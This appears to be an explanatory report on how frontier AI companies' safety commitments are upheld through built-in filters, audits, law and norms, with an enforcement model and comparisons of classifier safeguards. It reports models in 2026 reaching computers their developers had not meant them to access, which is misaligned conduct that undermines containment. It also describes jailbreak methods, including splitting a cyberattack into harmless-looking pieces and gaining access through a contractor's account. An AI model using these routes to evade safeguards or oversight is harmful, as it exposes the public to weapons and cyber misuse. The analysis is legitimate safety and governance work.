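# Which frontier AI safety commitments are built into systems, which are audited, and which rest on norms

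## What the companies have promised and what can hold a promise in place

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. They cover how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, hold back a model that is too dangerous to release, and report on all of this. The companies include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The commitments focus on severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control.

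Which AI models count as "frontier" changes over time. Sixteen companies accepted a definition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it can handle many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models.

Most of the promises began as voluntary, and many still are. A company can rewrite or ignore a voluntary promise, though some are much harder to abandon than others. Software carries out some promises on every user request. Others depend on an outside evaluator, a statute or a board of directors, and many depend only on the embarrassment a company would face for breaking its word.

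### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

Companies make these promises mainly in safety frameworks, their standing documents on severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of such documents and found that twelve developers had published one. Each framework sets thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. It also commits the company to test whether a model has reached a threshold and specifies what happens if it has.

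The usual building block is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the general form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. In Karnofsky's example, the capability is weapons advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are all someone needs to copy it. A developer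 that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached such a threshold, because developers can't ask novices to build and release a weapon. They can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and see how much novices gain. Most often, they ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the threshold, though it might have done better with other prompts or more tools. Good results leave open whether the model is close. Because of this uncertainty, some companies leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

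The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares thresholds based on capability, the amount of computing used to develop a model, and numerical estimates of risk. Capability is more directly linked to potential hazards than computing is, and it is currently easier to measure than risk, but on its own it can miss how people will use a system after release. A company can also start with the outcomes it regards as intolerable, describe the scenarios that could lead to them, and test for those scenarios.

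### From the White House in 2023 to the White House in 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made matching commitments on 12 September. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), lists internal and external testing before release, cybersecurity, labels on AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines how far the companies delivered.

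Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, a week after the September announcement. OpenAI followed with a beta version on 18 December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, according to Zhu. On 21 May, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, had agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, included a statement from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

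Legislators then used company frameworks as a foundation for rules including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. The analysis also covers version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, issued on 24 February 2026, which dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

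The most recent joint promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

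Observers judge the results of these three years differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a general movement from principles and voluntary commitments toward specific requirements in research, evaluation, deployment decisions and operations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability for the voluntary commitments as "failing", because companies report on themselves and revise their promises on their own. These judgements can both be true, because a company may make a promise part of its daily routine while outsiders can neither check that it has done so nor object when it stops.

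### What makes a promise expensive to break

Economists who study law enforcement have a simple way to think about this, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime. A company tends to keep a promise as long as

G < U + pS

Here G is the gain from breaking the promise, such as revenue from an earlier launch. U is the engineering work, delay, and trouble of getting permission involved in undoing the control that implements the promise. p is the chance that someone who matters will see the breach, and S is the sanction, meaning everything the company then loses. If the promise is only a sentence on a web page, U is close to zero, so keeping the promise in place depends almost entirely on pS.

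A built-in control is a technical mechanism that carries out a commitment without anyone deciding to comply each time, such as a filter that screens every request to a model. Such a control raises U because someone has to disable it before breaking the commitment, but it raises U very little if one engineer can turn it off from a settings page.

An outside check is an evaluation, certification or audit by a body other than the company, and it raises p. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates a demanding form, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". A check does little by itself if its findings have no consequences. The formula multiplies p by S, so the product is zero when there is no sanction, even if detection is certain.

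Law mostly raises S, through fines and court orders, though a duty to report also raises p. An internal body, such as a board committee or an officer with power to stop a launch, raises U where the company needs its consent. It also raises p within the company. The body's strength depends on how easily management can overrule or replace its members.

A commitment that rests on norms is supported only by reputation, staff opinion and habit. These supply some S, since customers can leave, employees can resign and journalists can report a broken commitment. Anthropic relies on these pressures quite openly for the safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Williams and Freund report that the company describes the goals as "no hard commitments" and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

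An example with invented figures shows how the terms combine. Suppose a company has promised to run a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Switching the filter off for three months would gain the company $20 million, from lower computing costs and from customers who no longer run into mistaken refusals. The table gives the cost of breaking the promise, in millions of dollars, under five arrangements.

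| What holds the promise (invented figures) | U | p | S | U + pS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 | 5.1 |
| Reputation and a law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 15.1 |
| Reputation and a built-in control | 18 | 0.1 | 50 | 23.0 |
| Reputation and an outside check | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 25.1 |
| Reputation, a law and an outside check | 0.1 | 0.5 | 150 | 75.1 |

If the company stands to gain $20 million by breaking the promise, it does so when only its reputation is at risk. It also breaks the promise under the law, even though the law triples the sanction, because the chance that anyone will notice is only one in ten. Either the built-in control or the outside check is enough to make the company keep the promise. If a rival then launches a popular product without a filter, raising the gain to $60 million, the company keeps the promise only when the law and the outside check are combined.

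Competition enters through G, the term that no safeguard controls. Karnofsky made the same point in the Carnegie Endowment primer, arguing that a voluntary promise will probably not hold a company back for long once enough money is at stake. Some frameworks allow for this with a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard or drop a delay because of what rivals do. Anthropic's policy had a narrow one in 2023, for an "extreme emergency", and a broader one from the second version on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, devotes an appendix to commitments related to competitors. One argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops while careless ones carry on may achieve little. But the clauses release the company from its promise when G is likely to be largest.

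The formula treats a company as one person weighing up money, but some employees keep promises because they believe in them, and some breaches happen because a team forgot or was in a hurry. It also leaves out an advantage of built-in controls, which is that a filter keeps running even when everyone forgets the promise. Nobody outside a company can measure the four quantities precisely. The formula is still useful for showing whether an arrangement encourages a company to keep its promise or break it, and which term is missing.

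### Five questions to ask of a commitment

Since U, p and S cannot be measured, it helps to ask related questions that can be answered. For U, the questions are who can undo the commitment, how fast, and with whose approval. For p, the question is who would notice, and for S, it is what would follow.

One small commitment that rests on norms is Microsoft's promise, in its February 2025 framework, to hold an explicit discussion every six months on how to improve the document. Microsoft could drop this promise on its own by editing the document. An outsider would notice a change in the wording but not a missed meeting, and neither would trigger a specific consequence. Zhu records that Microsoft changed the interval to twelve months in February 2026, citing alignment with regulatory obligations.

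Under version 3.0 of its policy, by contrast, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain its decisions to go ahead. When such a decision rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to existing risk, the report must be approved by the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. These internal bodies include people other than management, who would notice if the company did not ask for their approval. But the requirement to ask comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can amend, so it also matters who must approve an amendment.

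Many commitments are held in place by more than one mechanism. This report sorts each one by the mechanism that would remain if the company decided to abandon the commitment.

### Why a compound promise has to come apart first

An if-then commitment contains several promises. To keep the commitment "If the model crosses threshold X, safeguard Y will be on," the company must test the model in time and thoroughly enough to bring out what it can do, acknowledge when the results show that it has crossed X, switch Y on, and keep Y working. If Y is not ready, the company must also wait until it is.

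These parts can be held in place in different ways. Y may be a filter deep in the serving software that is hard to remove, while the decision that X has been crossed may belong to a few managers reading ambiguous test results. A company can then escape the promise without touching the filter, by declining to find that X has been crossed. The cost of breaking the whole promise is therefore the lowest U + pS among its parts. With the invented figures above, a promise that joins a built-in filter at 23.0 to a reputation-only judgement at 5.1 costs 5.1 to break.

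Honest errors can make a chain weak even when nobody wants to break it. If each of five parts works 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

Strengthening a safeguard can weaken the threshold that triggers it, because a costlier safeguard gives a company more to gain from not declaring that a model has reached the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on discussions at the 2025 Paris summit on behalf of the UK's AI institute and the OECD, had already included among its open questions how to make thresholds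 harder to game and what should happen when a model crosses one.

Some frameworks have left out part of the promise. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that Google DeepMind's first framework, unlike those of Anthropic and OpenAI, did not specify which safeguards went with which threshold and left the company to decide case by case. An outsider who knew that a model had crossed a threshold still could not have known what Google DeepMind had promised to do about it.

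A company can also shorten the chain by switching Y on for every model above a certain size, or as soon as it can no longer rule out X. The contestable judgement then matters much less, and the promise becomes nearly as firm as the filter.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Seoul text, the widest agreement of its kind among the developers, has a preamble and eight numbered clauses. The signatories describe the commitments as voluntary, so the answers to the first three questions are the same for all eight clauses. The company alone can undo them, as quickly as it can change its practice, and it needs nobody's approval. The preamble allows the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve, and a company that changes its approach will explain the change and its reasons in a public update. The text names no sanction for a breach, and the clauses differ mainly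 in who would notice one.

| Part of the text | What the company undertakes | Who would notice a breach | What holds it, as written | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France | Anyone | Norm, with a deadline | No minimum content beyond the clauses |
| I | Assess risks across the model's life, including before deployment | Staff, and outside evaluators where the company involves them | Norm, with an optional outside check | Outside results count "as appropriate" |
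| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is | Anyone, for the thresholds; staff, for the monitoring | Norm | The company draws its own line |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Anyone, for the explanation | Norm, around safeguards that may be built in | The duty is to "articulate" |
| IV | Set out a process for models at or over a threshold; proceed only if remaining risk is below it; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Anyone, for the process; staff, for the decision | Norm | The company's own assessment decides |
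| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Almost nobody | Norm | No amount and no measure |
| VI | Adhere to I–V, with assigned roles and sufficient resources | Staff and directors | Internal body | The company designs the body |
| VII | Be open about implementation, and tell governments more | Governments, in part | Norm | The company judges the exceptions |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Anyone | Norm | "They do not" is a valid answer |

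Clause IV, which drew the attention in 2024, first requires companies to set out a process. This is easy to verify, because the published framework either includes the process or does not. The clause then allows a company to go on only if "they assess" that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds, which leaves the judgement to the companies. Finally, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds. This is the firmest-sounding commitment in the document, but it too depends on the company's own assessment, against thresholds the company set under clause II, and outsiders do not see these judgements. The preamble also says that the approaches in clause IV may evolve.

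Clause III could become much firmer than the table suggests. It mentions "robust security controls" for the weights of unreleased models, and a company can build those controls into its systems. Clause I could gain an outside check if companies gave evaluators regular access before release. The Seoul text requires neither step, so a requirement would have to come from elsewhere, such as a statute or a contract.

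The enforcement model implies that signatories should have been best at keeping their promise to publish a framework by a set date, because anyone could check it. To a fair extent they were. By Zhu's dates, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published their first frameworks between 3 and 11 February 2025, around the Paris summit, although xAI's was a draft. Nvidia, a late signatory, published on 17 February. The public deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish after eight months without a framework.

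The twelve developers in Zhu's collection are all Seoul signatories, so eight of the twenty signatories have no framework in it: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. The number depends on what counts as a framework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, for example, cites an IBM document called an AI safety and governance framework. Even on a generous count, some signatories appear to have missed a deadline that everyone could see, as one would expect where p is high and S is small.

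### Weakened texts and broken promises

A promise can fail through a weakening, when a company changes the text to demand less or removes it, or through a lapse, when the company doesn't do what the text in force at the time required. Microsoft's change of its time limit from six months to twelve was a weakening. If a company had held no discussion for nine months under the old wording, that would have been a lapse.

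An early reported lapse followed the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, although nobody had amended the agreement.

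A single revision can be both a weakening and a lapse. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed a model's release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI weakened this commitment in the version of 30 June, where Zhu found it had replaced the threshold with a qualitative judgement about whether risks were acceptable. Zhu also found no changelog, post or statement from xAI explaining this revision or its three earlier ones. This looks like a lapse, because xAI had undertaken as a Seoul signatory to give public reasons when its approach changed. xAI could reply that a new text on its website is itself a public update, but its Seoul commitment was to give reasons too.

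The distinction matters for enforcement because a company that wants the gain G can choose its route. It can break the promise as it stands, at a cost of U + pS. Or it can rewrite the promise first and then do as it likes, at a cost of U + R, where R is whatever the revision costs in approvals, public notice and criticism. The promise holds only if G is smaller than the cheaper of the two, that is, if

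G < U + min(pS, R)

Suppose R is $3 million in the invented example. The figure for the strongest arrangement in the table, which includes a law and an outside check, falls from $75.1 million to $3.1 million, because both test conduct against a text that the company can change. The figure for the built-in control falls only from $23.0 million to $21.0 million, still above the original gain of $20 million, because the company has to dismantle the filter on either route. Auditors and regulators who hold a company to its published commitments therefore depend heavily on the rules for changing them. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a company that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within thirty days.

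Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic did better to drop its pause commitment openly than to keep one it would not have followed. On that view, the weakening replaced a future lapse. But they also think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model without adequate safeguards, because under the commitment such a release would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. In the terms above, the old wording attached an S to such a release, and the revision removed much of it.

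A weakening is also easier to detect than a lapse. Anyone with both versions of a document can find a weakening, even one the company never mentioned. A lapse usually happens inside the company and comes to light through an audit, a leak, an incident or the company's own admission. A public record with many weakenings and few lapses could therefore mean either that companies rarely break their promises or that they often do and nobody is in a position to tell.

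## Safeguards built into the systems that serve users

Software that acts on every request depends less on continued goodwill than any other mechanism for upholding a safety commitment. Companies use it mainly against misuse, meaning attempts to get dangerous help from a model. It works only while the developer controls how the model runs, and the developer can always adjust it. How reliably it upholds a commitment therefore depends on what it blocks and who is allowed to change it.

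### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, to troubleshoot an experiment with a respiratory virus. The user could work at a vaccine laboratory or want a weapon. OpenAI lists this kind of help among the dual-use work that its monitors restrict, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards that apply.

OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the user's account. Most users get the standard safeguards. If OpenAI has assessed an account as higher risk, it can apply a stricter setting, in which the model is trained to refuse a wider range of dual-use questions. A vetted life-sciences organisation may get a looser setting.

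Fast classifiers, which are small models that sort content into categories, check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model reviews only the conversations that at least one classifier flags. It identifies which type of threat, if any, the response falls under and blocks high-risk responses.

Astra can also refuse requests itself. OpenAI trains this refusal separately from the classifiers, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. In higher-risk uses, a further classifier monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to produce text. If they suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until another check clears or blocks it.

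Some dangerous projects consist of steps that each look acceptable on their own, so OpenAI also looks at accounts over longer periods. Accounts that exceed a risk threshold go to automated review and sometimes human review, and OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban them. A business that offers Astra inside its own product can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the business's other users.

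Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar arrangement. For cybersecurity, a probe checks the activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. The main difference is that, on most interfaces, blocked requests are answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

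| Step | OpenAI (Astra) | Anthropic (Fable 5.1) | Commitment it carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Standard, higher-risk or trusted account | General or verified access | Keep the most sensitive abilities for vetted users |
| Screening and blocking | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning model | Activation probe, then a classifier, then an older model | Have safeguards ready before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities |
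| The model's refusal | Safety training with a stricter setting | Safety training, plus standing instructions in the Claude app | Decline requests that the usage policy forbids |
| Logs and account action | Automated and human review, limits, bans | Later analysis of misuse patterns | Enforce the usage policy |

The safeguards in the second row carry out the if-then commitments in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology and chemistry and Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity. Anthropic applies its biology safeguards because it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

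The cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 have a weaker basis in written commitments. Anthropic places the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers and says it has "chosen" to do the extra blocking. If no text requires a safeguard, a company can drop it without weakening or breaching a commitment, however well engineered the safeguard is.

Google DeepMind's framework likewise ties safeguards to capability levels. For everyday harms, developers could choose how strictly Gemini's filters treated harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content, according to Google's 2025 documentation, while protections for children stayed on.

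### What the safeguards stop and what they cost

Anthropic published the first detailed measurements in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes classifiers its researchers trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, 86 percent of attacks succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 percent against the protected one. The protected model used 23.7 percent more computing and refused an additional 0.38 percent of conversations in a sample of 5,000.

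A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a system that starts with a probe of the activations, which uses very little compute, and runs a larger classifier only when needed. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. Its reported added compute was 3.5 percent, but this was relative to the previous generation of classifiers rather than to the model, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23.7 percent.

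The available results measure different things, and the last column of the table matters as much as the numbers.

| System | Harmful requests or attacks | Harmless requests refused | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Stopped 95.6% of automated attacks, against 14% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without | Anthropic |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | About one serious weakness per 200,000 attack queries | 0.05% of real traffic | Anthropic |
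| Fable 5.1 in the Claude app, classifiers off | Handled 99.5% of plainly harmful requests safely, against 94.7% without standing instructions | 0.34% | Anthropic |
| Astra, classifiers off | Refused 97.3% of high-risk biology attacks and 91.5% of cyber attacks | 2.2% in a separate biology test | OpenAI |
| Astra with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests | 4.7% | SecureBio, a nonprofit |

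Astra itself refused far more of the high-risk biology attacks in OpenAI's test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 5.8 percent. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to defeat earlier models. However, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training Astra, which makes the result more convincing. Astra did worse in SecureBio's test, answering about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, though part of the gap may come from SecureBio and OpenAI disagreeing about what a model should refuse. Astra also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

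Dangerous requests are so rare that even a very low rate of false refusals blocks many harmless requests for each dangerous one. If, to use invented figures, one request in a million is dangerous, a system that blocks 0.05 percent of traffic will block 500 requests in every million, and at least 499 of them will be harmless. These false refusals burden paying customers, so avoiding them is part of G, the gain from breaking the promise.

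A company may accept more false refusals when a model is new. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it eventually intended them to, including in work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

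The most useful measure of a safeguard's strength is the time an expert needs to beat it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safety rules across a range of forbidden requests. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time they needed rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past every system they tested, and the level of protection varied between companies. Several hours of expert work will discourage a casual user but will hardly deter a determined group, unless the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

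Tests of 2026 models suggest further progress. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a complete working cyberattack by giving Fable 5.1 only harmless-looking pieces of the job and leaving the critical steps to a weaker model. Four private firms that attacked Astra found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

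These firms worked for the companies whose products they tested, and a failed search doesn't prove there was nothing to find. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then fixed those jailbreaks. One measured part of that search used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip.

Developers and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a failure. In June 2026 a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a true jailbreak, which would have to get past the core safeguards and deliver meaningful help. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks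 it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure is classed as informational. The scale is a sensible way to set priorities, but it allows a filter to fail at its stated task without the failure being rated as serious.

### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Both companies therefore sell one model under several sets of rules, which is called tiered access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is available to organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. In November 2026 Anthropic kept this division for its next release and expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for access, according to its *Introducing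 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In OpenAI's tests of the exemption, Astra with standard access completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit for a software flaw. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, it completed 92 percent. For authorised mock attacks, the completion rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue users are still monitored, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced requests outside the programme's purpose.

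When safeguards depend this much on an account's status, the commitment is only as strong as the vetting and login security. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. An earlier failure at Anthropic shows why this matters. In April 2026 the company restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected partners because it judged the model too dangerous for the public. A group of outsiders reached it anyway with the help of a contractor's access, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The post is a second-hand account, but it describes a familiar weakness in computer security, since intruders who get in through someone else's access don't need to defeat a classifier.

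The companies write the entry criteria and approve the applicants, though the US government was also involved in one case. After an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, the government in June 2026 approved restoring it to a set of American organisations. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that finds flaws in code and suggests repairs. All Enterprise customers can use the product, but it does not give them direct access to the model.

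### Marking AI-generated content

The White House commitments of 2023 included labels on AI-generated content, which have become an ordinary technical feature. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a watermark by making small changes to the pixels of an image, the waveform of a sound or the choice of words in a text. People don't notice these changes, but a matching detector can find them. Under C2PA, an industry standard, software attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Anyone can read the record, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark survives more editing, though heavy rewriting can erase it from text.

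OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to ChatGPT's images in early 2024. Google said in May 2025 that it had put SynthID marks on more than 10 billion pieces of content. That figure doesn't measure what share of AI-generated material carries a mark, or how often the mark is still readable by the time someone sees the file.

Companies have adopted watermarking unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers, includes watermarking among its 37 indicators. In its summary of each company's progress, it credits only Google DeepMind with strong watermark protection. Part of the difference comes from the products, since Claude produces only text, the hardest medium to mark.

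Marking is also an easy promise to keep. It doesn't require companies to refuse requests or delay launches, so they gain little by dropping it. The fact that they still do it is therefore little evidence of whether they would keep more demanding safeguards under the same pressure.

### Who decides when the safeguards apply

The company, not this software, determines whether a model is dangerous enough to need these safeguards. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold in biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, the company still "decided to treat" the launch as High, which activated the safeguards. OpenAI chose caution, but it could have decided otherwise on the same evidence.

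OpenAI's leadership determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient after receiving a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override that group. A model's risk classification directly affects the safeguards its users encounter. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI rated High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, received the previous generation's safeguards.

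A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer sets the cutoff at which blocking begins. A lower cutoff blocks more dangerous requests and more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin" and can widen or narrow.

Such settings can change quickly, as they did for Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls following a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's tests indicated that less capable models could find the same software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company still trained a new classifier, which stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding work.

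Later changes mostly loosened the safeguards. On 7 August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was allowed to look for flaws in source code.

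Anthropic announced these changes and gave reasons for them, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes can block less without protecting less. But companies face more pressure to loosen a cutoff than to tighten it. Customers notice at once when a filter blocks their work, and they complain. If a company loosens the filter too far, the people who benefit have good reason to keep quiet, and only a tester who repeats the old attacks is likely to notice. In the enforcement model, dismantling the whole system has a high U, but moving the cutoff has a low U and, without outside testing, a low p.

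Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard meant to give deliberately worse help to people who seemed to be building rival frontier models, without telling them. The researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic made the intervention visible within 48 hours. Most critics welcomed the change, but it also shows how quickly a company can rework a built-in control when it wants to.

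Safeguards also fail through carelessness or incomplete coverage. In May 2025 xAI said someone had changed the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot on X without authorisation, bypassing the company's code review. Anthropic's tests show that the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 miss some forbidden requests to find flaws in compiled programs. The *AI Safety Index* found a more basic gap at xAI, which had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

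Almost every step in this chain disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without account checks, classifiers or logs. The model keeps its trained refusals, but a user with modest skill can train them away. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 when Anthropic investigated the Amazon report. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. A filter on Fable 5 cannot stop someone from finding such flaws with another capable model on their own machine.

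## Security of model weights and containment of models inside the company

The safeguards in the previous section do nothing against a thief who copies a model's weights, so companies also promise to keep the weights secret. They also have to confine the models, which now write and run code on company machines for hours at a time. In 2026, several models reached computers their developers had not meant them to access.

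### How a promise to protect weights becomes a control

Weights are files on company servers, so protecting them starts with reducing the number of people and programs that can open them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in the spring of 2026 the company removed standing access from some human and automated accounts and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

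With two-person approval, the system grants access to the weights only after a second employee agrees, so one dishonest employee isn't enough to steal them. If one employee in a thousand would steal the weights, and dishonest employees don't seek each other out, about one pair in a million consists of two thieves. The benefit disappears if the second person approves every request without reading it.

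Capping the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. In a hypothetical example, one terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes to copy out at 10 gigabits per second, but a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic adopted an early version of such a cap in May 2025, along with two-person approval. Its clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

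A cap on how fast data can leave the network only delays the theft of weights, so the company also needs logs and someone who reads them. Hardware can also help by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a chip that has checked which software it is running.

Unlike filters on user requests, access controls on model weights mainly restrain thieves and employees, not the company itself, and management can loosen them by changing a list of permissions. In the enforcement model, U is moderate at best, and p is very low because outsiders can't see the controls.

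### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

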